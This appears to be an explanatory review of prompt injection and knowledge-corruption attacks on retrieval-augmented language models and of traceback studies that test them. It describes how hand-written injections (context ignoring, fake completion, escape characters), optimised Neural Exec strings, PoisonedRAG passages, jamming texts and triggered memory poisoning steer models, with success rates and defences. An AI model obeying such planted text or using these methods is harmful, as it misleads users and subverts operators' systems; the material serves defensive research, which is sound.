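# Prompt injection and knowledge corruption attacks on retrieval-augmented language models, and how traceback studies test them

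## How outside text can steer a language model's answer

Prompt injection and knowledge corruption are two families of attack on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, search assistants and software agents. Many systems give the model extra material along with the user's question, such as web pages, company files, e-mails or notes that an agent stored earlier. Both attacks work through this material, which is called the context. Anyone who can add text to it may be able to change the answer. Context traceback is the search for the texts in the context that caused a bad answer. Researchers test traceback methods by planting malicious texts themselves, letting the attack succeed, and checking whether the method finds those texts.

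### From a question to a retrieved answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common way to supply context to a language model. A model stores facts in its parameters, the numbers set during training, where they are hard to update or trace to a source. Lewis, Perez and colleagues connected a model to a searchable collection of texts and trained the combined system, which beat earlier systems on three question-answering tasks. The attack studies instead assume that the model is not trained further and that software pastes the retrieved texts into its prompt.

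Such a system has three parts: a knowledge database that holds the texts, a retriever that searches it, and the language model. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out how they work together. An encoder turns every text $T_i$ in the database into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts about similar things near one another. When a query $q$ arrives, an encoder turns that into a vector too, and the retriever gives every text a score:

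$$s(q, T_i) = \mathrm{sim}\big(f_Q(q),\ f_T(T_i)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for queries and texts (some retrievers use one encoder for both), and sim measures how close the two resulting vectors are, for example by the cosine of the angle between them. The retriever keeps the $k$ texts with the highest scores. The software then joins an instruction, those $k$ texts and the query into one prompt, which the model uses to write its answer.

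Retrieval filters out nearly all the texts in a large database. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a paper that presents a traceback method, reports some tests on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions with a knowledge database of 2,681,468 texts. In these tests, the system retrieved 50 texts per query, so about one text in 54,000 reached the model. A malicious text must be retrieved before it can affect the answer. But the retrieval score measures only how close a text is to the query, not who wrote it or whether it is true, so a false page on the right subject can outrank a true one.

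### Why the model has no firm boundary between reading and obeying

The model processes retrieved text in the same way as the rest of the prompt. The developer's instruction, the user's question and the retrieved pages form one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), from which the model predicts the next token.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for ordinary data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by giving the database engine the input in a form that it can never interpret as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C argues that the same fix can't be applied to language models, because they make no inherent distinction between data and instructions.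 For example, if a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it, the model may do so. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this, and advises developers to limit what a deceived model can do.

Developers mark the parts of a prompt with separators and role labels such as "user" or "tool". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these markings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. One reason is that models identify who is speaking by how a text is written rather than by its label, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*.

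Ordinary language models map instructions and data into the same vector space. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that any model that does this without some enforced separation cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection. The proof leaves open how often attacks on a well-defended system will work, and it depends on the shared space, which designers can change. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a model that rotates the vectors of data, so that the same word has one representation in an instruction and another in a document. Models with this change scored better on a measure of how well they separate instructions from data, even without special safety training.

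A better score against prompt injection does not guarantee that a model keeps instructions separate from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this separation, including how to define it precisely, among the field's open problems, and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics. Attackers have got models to follow planted instructions even after developers trained those models to recognise the markers that separate instructions from data.

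### An instruction and a false statement

Prompt injection exploits this missing boundary directly. The malicious text contains an instruction, and the model follows it instead of the user's. In the first reported cases, the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker can also put the instruction in a web page, an e-mail or a code repository that somebody else's system later retrieves. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant, among other systems. Every prompt injection in the traceback studies is of this indirect kind.

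In a knowledge corruption attack, the attacker plants texts in a knowledge database or an agent's memory, and the model repeats their content. The texts need no instructions and are often plain false statements. Zou and colleagues introduced the term with an example that later papers reused, in which the attacker picks the target query "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the target answer "Tim Cook", a long-time head of Apple.

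*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), another traceback paper, uses this case to compare the two kinds of attack, which both lead to the same wrong answer. The prompt injection is an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and output Tim Cook's name, while the corrupted text contains only the false claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI.

A model that never obeyed instructions in retrieved documents could still repeat the documents' false claims, because the user asked it to take facts from them. Tools built to detect instructions can also miss false claims. Wang and colleagues point out in the AttnTrace paper that PromptLocate, a method for finding injected instructions, cannot by design find corrupted knowledge.

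Still, the two families overlap. "Prompt injection" describes what the malicious text does, while "knowledge corruption" describes where it sits, so both labels can apply to the same text. The clearest case is jamming, an attack that makes a RAG system refuse to answer. Both traceback papers classify it as knowledge corruption because the attacker plants the text in the knowledge database. Yet the jamming texts that Wang and colleagues list in the TracLLM paper are instructions to set aside the model's other material and reply with a refusal. Another test in that paper plants two texts that work together. One attributes a false claim to an unreliable source, and the other instructs the model to answer from that source.

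The AttnTrace paper distinguishes prompt injection, which uses malicious instructions, from knowledge corruption, which "can also leverage disinformation". Zou and colleagues had contrasted the two more sharply. They granted that an attacker could plant an ordinary prompt injection in a RAG database, but expected it to work less well there because nothing in it is designed to make the retriever select it, and because detectors were already good at spotting injected instructions.

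### What the attacker knows and controls

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the studies here, the attacker usually wants the model to give a particular wrong answer, and in nearly all of them the attacker can add text but cannot alter the model.

Attackers can often get text into a model's retrieval sources easily. Anyone can publish a web page, and an insider can write to a company's files. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Their own attack needs far fewer changes, planting only a few texts for each target query (five in the main experiments). *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per query, on the grounds that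 a single text is easier to plant and harder to notice.

A white-box attacker has access to a system's internal parameters, while a black-box attacker does not. These terms are only clear when the part of the system is specified, and Zou and colleagues apply them to the retriever. Their white-box attacker can inspect the retriever's parameters but cannot read the knowledge database, inspect the language model or send it a query. Their black-box attacker has no access to the retriever either. The white-box case is realistic because some systems use public retrievers. ChatRTX, a RAG program from the chip maker Nvidia, uses one by default that anyone can download.

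Wang and colleagues use "white-box" much more broadly in the AttnTrace paper, for an attacker who can see the instruction, the whole context and the language model's parameters, and can insert any text. Few real attackers would have this much access. Wang and colleagues assume it to make the test hard for the defender, but many of the attacks in the paper don't use it, and the simplest is one sentence that anybody could write.

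### An investigation that starts from a bad answer

Prevention tries to stop malicious text from having any effect, while detection tries to recognise it, typically before the model's answer does harm. Context traceback starts after the model has produced a bad output. A user may have complained about the answer, a fact-checking program may have flagged it, or a developer may have found it in testing. A detector can also flag an attack, but when the context runs to many thousands of words, that does not show which passage caused the problem. The traceback papers describe their work as forensic analysis after an attack and as a complement to prevention and detection.

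*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) follows the OpenAI example through to this stage. An attacker plants texts in the knowledge database, a user asks who runs OpenAI, and the system names Tim Cook. The user reports the question and the wrong answer to the company that operates the system, which then runs a traceback method to identify the texts responsible. In this set-up, the investigator can search the whole knowledge database but cannot see the attacker's strategy or the parameters of the retriever and the model, much like a company that rents both components from a supplier.

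They favor this approach because, they argue, prevention keeps failing. RobustRAG, for instance, has the model answer from each retrieved text separately and then combines the answers, but it fails once the attacker controls more than half of the retrieved texts. Traceback can help there by identifying which texts the operator should delete and perhaps where they came from.

A traceback investigation begins only if someone notices a wrong answer, and people tend to miss subtle falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues also assume that users report honestly, and they set aside wrong answers not caused by an attack. A real operator would receive reports of those too, since models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them.

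### The attacks in the tests

Before a traceback experiment can begin, the attack has to work. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test queries for which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. For $M$ target queries $q_1, \dots, q_M$ with target answers $r_1, \dots, r_M$:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r_i \text{ appears in the model's answer to } q_i\,\big]$$

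The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Both the AttnTrace and the TracLLM papers check the condition by looking for the target answer as a string in the output. This check takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it is crude, because an answer that mentions Tim Cook only to deny that he runs OpenAI would count as a success for the attacker. Even with no malicious text in the database, the model in the TracLLM tests produced the target answer for 5% of queries on NQ and 17% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning. The desired output is instead a refusal in jamming attacks and a harmful action in attacks on agents.

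The table lists the 15 attacks in the AttnTrace evaluation. Wang and colleagues planted three malicious texts for each query and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. They put the prompt injections into long documents from MuSiQue, a question-answering dataset whose contexts average about 11,000 words, and the attacks on RAG into the NQ database. The last five attacks target the memory of EHRAgent, an agent that works with health records. These attacks plant false records that take effect only when a query contains a trigger phrase, and they differ in how the attacker chooses that phrase.

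| Target | Attack | What the attacker plants | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long document (prompt injection) | Base Attack | A plain instruction to give the target answer to the target query | 77% |
| | Context Ignoring | The same instruction, with an order to disregard everything else | 83% |
| | Escape Characters | The same instruction, set off by a formatting character | 81% |
| | Fake Completion | The same instruction, after text that makes the original task look finished | 66% |
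| | Combined Attack | The same instruction with all three of these additions | 86% |
| | Neural Exec | The same instruction inside strings that an automated search produced | 57% |
| RAG knowledge database | PoisonedRAG, black-box | False passages, written without access to the retriever | 49% |
| | PoisonedRAG, white-box | False passages, fitted to the retriever's parameters | 54% |
| | Jamming, insufficient information | Text that makes the model refuse because it supposedly knows too little | 56% |
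| | Jamming, correctness | Text that makes the model refuse because an answer might mislead | 32% |
| Agent's memory | GCG | Records with a trigger from a method first used against models with safety training | 87% |
| | CPA | Records with a trigger from a method first used against retrievers | 86% |
| | AutoDAN | Records with a trigger from a method for jailbreaks, prompts that get round safety training | 89% |
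| | BadChain | Records with a trigger from a method first used against step-by-step reasoning prompts | 76% |
| | AgentPoison | Records with a trigger from a method designed for agents' memories | 93% |

Elaborate attacks did not always beat simple ones. Neural Exec, the only one of the six prompt injections that relies on an automated search, had the lowest success rate, 20 percentage points below the plain instruction. Comparisons between the three groups mean little because the tasks and the definitions of success differ. Even the figures in a single row are approximate. With the same model, database and number of planted texts, Wang and colleagues reported success rates of 37% and 48% for the two jamming attacks in the TracLLM paper, while the AttnTrace paper reports 56% and 32%.

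The TracLLM paper covers the same 15 attacks but gives the total as 13, because it leaves out its two default attacks, the Base Attack and the black-box version of PoisonedRAG. It tests those two separately in its main experiments. Jinyuan Jia of Pennsylvania State University co-wrote the PoisonedRAG paper and both traceback papers, which probably helps explain why PoisonedRAG is a default. Zhang and colleagues, who work elsewhere, also report on 15 attacks, but their list is different and includes three adaptive attacks that they designed to get past their own traceback method.

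## Experiments with injected instructions

The six prompt injections in the traceback tests are variations on one sentence, an instruction to give the target answer. *Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) distinguishes the payload, which is the instruction the attacker wants the model to carry out, from the execution trigger, which is the text that gets the model to treat the payload as a command instead of as part of the document. Execution triggers are unrelated to the trigger phrases in attacks on agents' memories. The Base Attack is the payload alone, and each of the other five injections adds a different kind of execution trigger.

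A researcher who holds the payload, the document and the model fixed and changes only the surrounding text can attribute any difference in success to that text. The earliest experiments were much less controlled.

### From typed commands to retrieved pages

According to Pasquini and colleagues, the first public examples of prompt injection came from social media users, who showed that a simple typed command could make a model drop its task. In September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison described the problem in a post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. That month, Branch and colleagues published a paper on hand-written adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong.

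Later that year, Perez and Ribeiro published what Pasquini and colleagues call the first formal study. According to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), they attacked text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, with two aims. In goal hijacking, the attacker gets the model to print a chosen phrase instead of doing its job. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets it to reveal the developer's hidden instructions. They also noticed that the models were very sensitive to escape characters and delimiters, the marks that separate one piece of text from the next. The prompt injections in the traceback tests are all forms of goal hijacking.

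In that study the attacker was the user, and the victim was the company that ran the application. In the indirect attacks that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in 2023, the user was the victim. An indirect attacker may also be unable to try different wordings until one works, as a user can. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* that a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV may never see the screening system. Such an attacker needs a wording that works on the first try, against an unknown prompt and an unknown model. The hand-written attacks in the traceback tests are all short, generic texts of this sort.

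### How the hand-written attacks work

The **Base Attack** relies only on the model's failure to separate the text it reads from the instructions it follows. Liu and colleagues call it the Naive Attack, and the earliest source they cite for it is Willison's 2022 post. In the traceback version, Wang and colleagues made the injected instruction conditional on the target query, so an attacker would have to guess what the user will ask. They used GPT-3.5 to write the false answers and put copies of the instruction at random places in the document.

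In a **Context Ignoring** attack, the attacker adds an order to disregard whatever came before. Liu and colleagues credit this attack to Branch and colleagues and to Perez and Ribeiro, among others. An assistant has to let later instructions override earlier ones because users change their minds. The attack exploits this, since the model can't reliably tell that the new instruction came from a document rather than the user. Pasquini and colleagues compared 12 hand-written execution triggers, and a context-ignoring trigger by Perez and Ribeiro worked best on average.

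In an **escape character** attack, the attacker puts a formatting character, such as a line break, before the instruction. Liu and colleagues trace the idea to Willison's 2022 post. A line break marks the end of a paragraph or section in ordinary writing, and Pasquini and colleagues think it similarly signals in a prompt that the previous context is over. The model may then read what follows as something new. This fits Perez and Ribeiro's earlier observation that models are sensitive to delimiters.

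The **fake completion** attack comes from Willison's May 2023 post, *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*. Some developers had proposed enclosing untrusted text in special marks so that the model would treat it as data. The attacker writes text that looks like the model's answer to the user's request, then adds a new instruction. The request appears to be finished, so the instruction looks like the next task. The attack exploits models' confusion about who wrote which text, which Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell later measured. An attacker who knows the user's task can forge an answer that fits it. Liu and colleagues assumed the attacker does not know the task, so they used a generic statement that it was finished.

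**Combined Attack.** Liu and colleagues designed this attack themselves by putting the three additions together in front of one instruction.

Early work showed that such attacks were possible but gave little idea of how often they succeed or which is most effective. Liu and colleagues described the existing papers and posts as mostly case studies and built a benchmark to replace them.

### A benchmark of 49 task pairs

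Their benchmark starts from a formal definition. An application does a task for its user by joining an instruction $s_u$ to some data $x_u$ and sending both to a model $f$. The attacker has another task in mind, with its own instruction $s_a$ and data $x_a$. An attack $A$ is any rule for building altered data out of these pieces:

$$\tilde{x} = A(x_u, s_a, x_a)$$

The model now receives $s_u \oplus \tilde{x}$, where $\oplus$ joins two texts in order. The attack succeeds if the application does the attacker's task instead of the user's. The attacker can change the data but not the user's instruction or the model. Liu and colleagues also require the altered data to contain an instruction, with or without its own data, so false statements alone do not qualify.

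The benchmark covers seven tasks: spotting duplicate sentences, correcting grammar, detecting hate speech, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment, detecting spam and summarising. Each can be the user's task or the attacker's, which gives 49 pairs. When both were the same classification task, Liu and colleagues chose examples with different correct answers so they could tell whose text the model had classified. They ran the Combined Attack on ten models, ranging from 7 billion parameters to GPT-4.

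They did not simply count successes. Their attack success value (ASV) measures how well the model performs the attacker's task while under attack:

$$\mathrm{ASV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m\big(f(s_u \oplus \tilde{x}_i),\ y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct answer to the attacker's task in example $i$, and $m$ scores the output against it. For the five classification tasks, $m$ is 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. For grammar correction and summarising, $m$ measures overlap with a reference text. Liu and colleagues sampled $N = 100$ examples for each pair of tasks.

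ASV depends both on whether the model follows the injected instruction and on how well it performs the injected task. When the injected task was summarising, GPT-4's ASV was only about 0.4, but the model scored just 0.41 on the same task when asked directly. Liu and colleagues therefore added a matching rate, which replaces the correct answer $y_i$ with the output the model gives when it receives the injected task directly. For summaries this rate was around 0.8, so the attack had worked well, and the low ASV reflected the model's limited ability to match the reference summaries.

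The next table compares the attacks' average results on two models across all 49 pairs. The last row gives each model's average score on the same seven tasks when it received them openly, which is roughly the highest ASV an attack could reach.

| Attack | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Attack | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Escape Characters | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Context Ignoring | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Fake Completion | 0.70 | 0.66 |
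| Combined Attack | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| No attack, task given directly | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The Combined Attack scored highest on both models and came close to the maximum on GPT-4. It beat Fake Completion, the strongest of its three parts, by only 0.05 on each model. The injected instruction alone reached more than 80% of the maximum, so most of the attack's effect came from the instruction itself.

Across the ten models, the Combined Attack had an average ASV of 0.62 and an average matching rate of 0.78. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and ASV. Liu and colleagues suspected that this was because larger models follow instructions better, including the attacker's. Ten models from several companies are weak evidence for a general rule, and newer results don't fit it neatly. Wang and colleagues found that the Base Attack worked for 60% of queries on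 GPT-5, compared with 77% on the small Llama, a far weaker model.

These figures come from 2023 models in a setting that was rather easy for the attacker. The user's data was usually a sentence or a short message, and the injected instruction came at the end. In the traceback tests, the instruction is somewhere in a document of thousands of words. The attacks also rank differently there. Fake Completion was the second most successful attack in the benchmark, but it did worse than the bare instruction in the AttnTrace tests. This may be because a false announcement that the task is finished is less convincing when the document continues for another twenty pages, but nobody has tested that explanation.

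Liu and colleagues also tested ten defences. Delimiters lowered the Combined Attack's average ASV on GPT-4 only from 0.75 to about 0.48, so Willison was right that they would not solve the problem. Rewording the data before passing it to the model worked better, lowering the ASV to about 0.21. However, it also reduced GPT-4's score for grammar correction from 0.48 to 0.01, presumably because the rewording had already removed the errors that the user wanted corrected.

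### Strings found by automated search

All the attacks in the benchmark were hand-written, and Liu and colleagues suggested that future work optimise them. Pasquini and colleagues did so a few months later with Neural Exec, a white-box attack on the language model. It uses an automated search to find the strings around the payload, without changing the payload itself. They aimed to find a universal execution trigger that would work with any payload in any prompt.

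The resulting strings look like gibberish, but many contain fragments of code, such as the marks that begin or end a comment. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that models learn code and ordinary language together, and that these fragments work as a compact way to close one context and open another. Other strings resemble the markers developers use to show where an instruction begins. The researchers had barred the search from using the exact markers, but it still produced near-copies, which a filter that removes only the official markers would miss.

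For the main test, Pasquini and colleagues searched for a separate execution trigger for each of four open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and OpenChat 3.5). They then tested the triggers on 100 combinations of prompts and payloads that they had not used in the search. The attacks succeeded 91% of the time on average, and on each model they succeeded at least twice as often as the best of the 12 hand-written triggers. Another language model judged whether the target model had carried out the payload. An attack counted as a success even if the target model also did the user's task, which is a looser standard than requiring the payload to replace that task completely.

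The strings did not transfer well between models. The one made for OpenChat 3.5 did worse than the best hand-written trigger on two of the three other models. Starting the search from a hand-written trigger instead of random text produced a string that was slightly weaker on its own model but transferred much better. The strings also kept working after the model they were made for was trained further. Pasquini and colleagues made one for Mistral-7B, and it beat the best hand-written trigger on all five modified versions they tried.

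Limited transfer between models may help explain Neural Exec's low success rate in the AttnTrace tests, which used Llama-3.1-8B, a model not included in the original experiments. The documents were also far longer, which may have lowered the rate. The rate is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve by running a new search against Llama-3.1-8B.

Pasquini and colleagues also tested whether an attack would survive retrieval, which Zou and colleagues had considered a weak point of ordinary prompt injections. Pasquini and colleagues embedded the attack in ordinary text on the query's subject and designed the strings to disturb that text's meaning as little as possible. RAG software usually cuts documents into chunks, and an attack fails if a cut splits it or if the retriever doesn't select its chunk. With chunks of 500 characters, about 80% of the Neural Exec attacks reached the model's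 prompt intact. Hand-written attacks did worse, mainly because they contain line breaks, where the software tends to cut.

This test measured only retrieval, so the 80% is not a success rate for the whole attack. To test the whole attack, Pasquini and colleagues hid a harmless instruction on one author's personal web page and asked HuggingChat, a public assistant with web search, who that author was. The assistant followed the instruction. The same text also worked on the other four chat models the service offered. It transferred better than in the controlled test, but this was a single attempt.

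### Controlled tests in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, researchers have paid more attention to how they test defences. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier studies had overstated how well defences work. They called for testing defences against both existing and adaptive attacks, over a wide range of user tasks and injected instructions, and for checking that the model still does its normal work. Under these conditions, existing defences did less well than their designers had reported. Several of these researchers, including Yupei Liu, Jinyuan Jia and Neil Gong, had also built the 2023 benchmark.

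*PIArena* (2026) finds a similar gap in benchmarks. Most supply useful data but lack what a researcher needs to evaluate a defence thoroughly. Some test models on ordinary tasks such as question answering and summarising, while others put agents in simulated environments, which often take a lot of work to set up.

In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (July 2026), Karanjai, Lu and colleagues studied prompt injection through network logs. Companies now use language models to read these logs, sort alerts and help investigate break-ins. Logs record what outside computers send, so an outsider can get text into them without breaking into anything. The text then stays in storage until an analyst asks the model a question. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues call this passive prompt injection. They built a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, a fifth of them malicious, and tested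 three production models. The attacks aimed to hide suspicious activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output.

Four years after the first demonstrations, planted instructions still worked 83.4% of the time on average against models in commercial use without special defences, and the highest rate was 88.2%. These rates are not directly comparable with the 2023 results, because the tasks and the definitions of success differ.

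Karanjai and colleagues then combined input filtering, stronger model instructions and output checks. The combination reduced attacks by 90.4% and left what they call a residual vulnerability of 8.4%. If that figure is a success rate, about 87.5% of attacks succeeded without these defences, so the results seem to describe something close to the worst case rather than the average. Whether 8.4% is tolerable depends on how often an attacker can try. It means roughly one success in twelve attempts, and sending another line of text to a public server takes almost no effort. Repeated attempts are probably not independent, because a defence that stops a text once may well stop it again, but an attacker can change the text. Karanjai and colleagues conclude that people should keep overseeing decisions that matter for security.

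Another attack split instructions into fragments spread across several log entries. Each fragment looks harmless to a filter that checks one entry at a time, but the model reads them all together. This attack succeeded 76.4% of the time, only slightly less often than the ordinary attacks. It also matters for traceback, because no single entry contains the instruction that caused the bad answer.

### What a fixed set of wordings can and cannot test

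Researchers who plant an instruction know exactly where the malicious text is, which is rarely the case in real incidents. They can also show that the text caused a change in the model's output by comparing the output with and without it. In the AttnTrace tests, for example, the model produced none of the six attacks' target answers when the document was clean. A single reliable success is enough to show that a system is vulnerable to that attack.

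Failed attacks are much harder to interpret, because the defence may have dealt with the underlying weakness or may have reacted to some detail of the wording. Known-answer detection, one of the defences in the 2023 benchmark, is a good example. It gives the model a secret code and asks it to repeat the code while ignoring the data that follows. If the model doesn't return the code, something in the data has probably overridden the request. This was the best detector Liu and colleagues tried. With GPT-4, its average miss rate for Combined Attacks was at most 12% on each of the seven user tasks.

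Liu and colleagues then ran the detector on the simpler attacks, with sentiment analysis as the injected task. When the user's task was grammar correction, it missed 53% of the bare instructions, 76% of the Context Ignoring attacks and 86% of the Fake Completions, but caught every Escape Characters attack. Most of the attacks it missed in this setting succeeded. The detector worked best on attacks containing a formatting character, including the Combined Attack, the strongest in the benchmark. Someone who tested only that attack could reasonably but wrongly have assumed that the detector would also catch the weaker ones.

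The six prompt injections in the AttnTrace evaluation all carry the same kind of payload, which aims to produce a wrong answer to one known question, so they are not six independent tests of traceback. A traceback method that recognises the payload, or the model's reaction to it, could do well on all six regardless of the surrounding text. That would be useful if real attackers wrote similar payloads, but many would prefer a slanted summary, a leaked file or an omission, where there may be no target string to search for.

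There are also many more than six techniques. *SoK* (2026), which breaks prompt injection into its component techniques, includes encoded text, switches between languages, forged messages from software tools, instructions that take effect only if the model refuses something else, and payloads split into fragments, like those in the log study. Wang and colleagues added a fragmented attack to the AttnTrace paper, splitting each instruction into four pieces and scattering them through a long document. They found current models fairly robust to it and removed the user's own instruction from the prompt for the traceback test. Karanjai and colleagues tested other models, with log entries as the context, and found that fragmented attacks usually worked.

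## Experiments with false documents planted in a knowledge database

A planted document does no harm unless a search returns it. Researchers studied the search step by itself before anyone tried to change a language model's answers by planting documents. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) attacked dense retrievers, which compare queries and texts as vectors. They wanted passages that would appear among the top 20 results for a wide range of queries, including queries the attacker had never seen. They call this attack corpus poisoning.

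Zhong and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the retriever's parameters and a training set of queries. They generated 50-token passages with an automated search, added them to the NQ database and tested them on held-out queries. On Contriever, a widely used public retriever, a single passage reached the top 20 results for 84.2% of these queries, and adding ten passages raised the rate to 98.1%. Retrievers trained on matched questions and passages were generally harder to attack. With 50 passages, the rate was 34.3% on one of them, ANCE, and 18.8% on a version of another, DPR. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the database, the rate was at least 50% on all five retrievers in the main test.

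The passages also worked on subjects they were not made for. Fifty passages made from NQ queries reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions in a financial collection. But they almost never worked on other retrievers, with success below 0.5% even on closely related models and zero on models from different families. BM25, an older method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, never returned them.

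Most of these passages were gibberish, so they could crowd out useful results but contained no claim for a language model to repeat. When Zou and colleagues later tested corpus poisoning on a complete RAG system, the retriever selected 99% of the planted passages, but the model gave the target answer for only 1% of queries.

### The two conditions in PoisonedRAG

PoisonedRAG adds the missing half. Let $q_1, \dots, q_M$ be the target queries and $r_1, \dots, r_M$ the target answers, as before. $D$ is the clean database and $\Gamma$ is the set of planted texts, with $N$ texts for each query. Zou and colleagues state the attacker's problem as

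$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}\big(q_i;\ \mathcal{E}(q_i;\ D\cup\Gamma)\big)=r_i\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{E}(q_i;\ D\cup\Gamma)=\mathrm{Retrieve}(q_i,\ f_Q,\ f_T,\ D\cup\Gamma)\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,M$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of $k$ texts that the retriever picks from the corrupted database. The first line is the attack success rate, which the attacker wants to maximise. Under the constraint in the second line, the attacker's texts reach the model only if the retriever picks them.

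The attacker cannot solve this problem exactly, because in this threat model the attacker can neither read the database nor query the model. Zou and colleagues therefore derive two conditions for a single planted text $P$, one from each line:

- **Retrieval condition:** $P$ is among the $k$ texts that the retriever selects for the target query.
- **Generation condition:** the model gives the target answer when $P$ is its only context.

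A planted text must be similar enough to the query to be retrieved, and it must also lead the model to the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict, since a text that closely resembles the query may not support that answer. PoisonedRAG aims to satisfy both. Its black-box and white-box versions differ only in how they meet the first condition. The white-box attacker can fit the text to the retriever's parameters, while the black-box attacker needs a text that almost any retriever would score as similar to the query.

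Only the first condition is necessary, although Zou and colleagues describe both that way. The second is more of a rule of thumb. A text that convinces the model on its own will probably also help when other texts surround it, but some attacks use texts that work only in combination, like the pair in the TracLLM tests. This matters for traceback because Zhang and colleagues based the method in *Who Taught the Lie?* on the same two properties.

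Partial attacks tested what each condition contributes. On NQ, the retriever always selected texts that matched the query but made no false claim, and these produced the target answer for only 3% of queries. When the attack used false passages that were not adapted to the retriever, the retriever selected 48% of them and the attack succeeded for 69% of queries. On HotpotQA, the same kind of passages succeeded every time. An attacker therefore needs no special technique for some questions, and an honest mistake on a relevant page might have a similar effect.

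### The original results

Zou and colleagues used the NQ database and two larger ones. HotpotQA has 5,233,329 texts, and MS-MARCO, which comes from web pages, has 8,841,823. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers for each database. GPT-4 generated a wrong answer to each question, and the researchers checked these answers by hand. Without an attack, the default system correctly answered 70% of the questions for NQ, 80% for HotpotQA and 83% for MS-MARCO.

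They then planted five texts per question and had the system retrieve five. The table gives the black-box success rates.

| Model | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 2 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 93% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 95% | 98% | 91% |
| Vicuna-7B | 88% | 94% | 89% |
| Vicuna-13B | 95% | 97% | 92% |
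| Vicuna-33B | 91% | 96% | 89% |
| Share of planted texts retrieved | 96% | 100% | 89% |

Access to the retriever helped less than one might expect. With this white-box access, attack success rates were mostly a little higher on NQ, but on MS-MARCO the rate fell to 74% with LLaMA-2-13B. Zou and colleagues suspect that fitting a text to the retriever sometimes damages its meaning.

These rates come from searching the models' answers for the target answer as a string. The researchers also read the answers for five of the models on NQ. For GPT-4, they counted a success rate of 92%, compared with 97% from the string search. Some of the planted passages set their false claim in an alternate universe. In one case GPT-4 reported that the claim held only there, but the string search still counted its answer as a success for the attacker.

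The choice to plant five texts and retrieve five matters much more, because the model then usually receives only planted texts, with no correct source to contradict them. Zou and colleagues varied the mixture in a separate test. With one planted text and four clean ones, the black-box attack on NQ succeeded for 48% of queries, which is arguably more worrying than the 97%. The rate rose to 76% with two planted texts, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five.

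The planted texts rarely affected answers to other questions. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 other questions from NQ. The system retrieved black-box texts for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. It retrieved white-box texts for 0.9%, and 0.4% of the answers changed. An operator who monitored only the system's overall accuracy would see no sign of the attack.

More elaborate systems reduced the success rate without stopping the attack. Self-RAG and CRAG, which check whether retrieved texts are relevant or useful, still gave the target answer for 73% to 87% of queries in the black-box tests. A relevance check doesn't help much against a false text that is about the question. The attack succeeded less often against an agent that searched in several steps, with rates of 72% on NQ, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO.

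Zou and colleagues also tried four defences:

- **Rewording the query** before the search, so that planted texts no longer match it. On NQ this lowered black-box success from 97% to 87%, and on MS-MARCO from 91% to 79%.
- **Filtering by perplexity**, a measure of how unlikely a text looks to a language model. The planted passages were mostly fluent, so a filter strict enough to catch them also discarded a large share of the clean texts.
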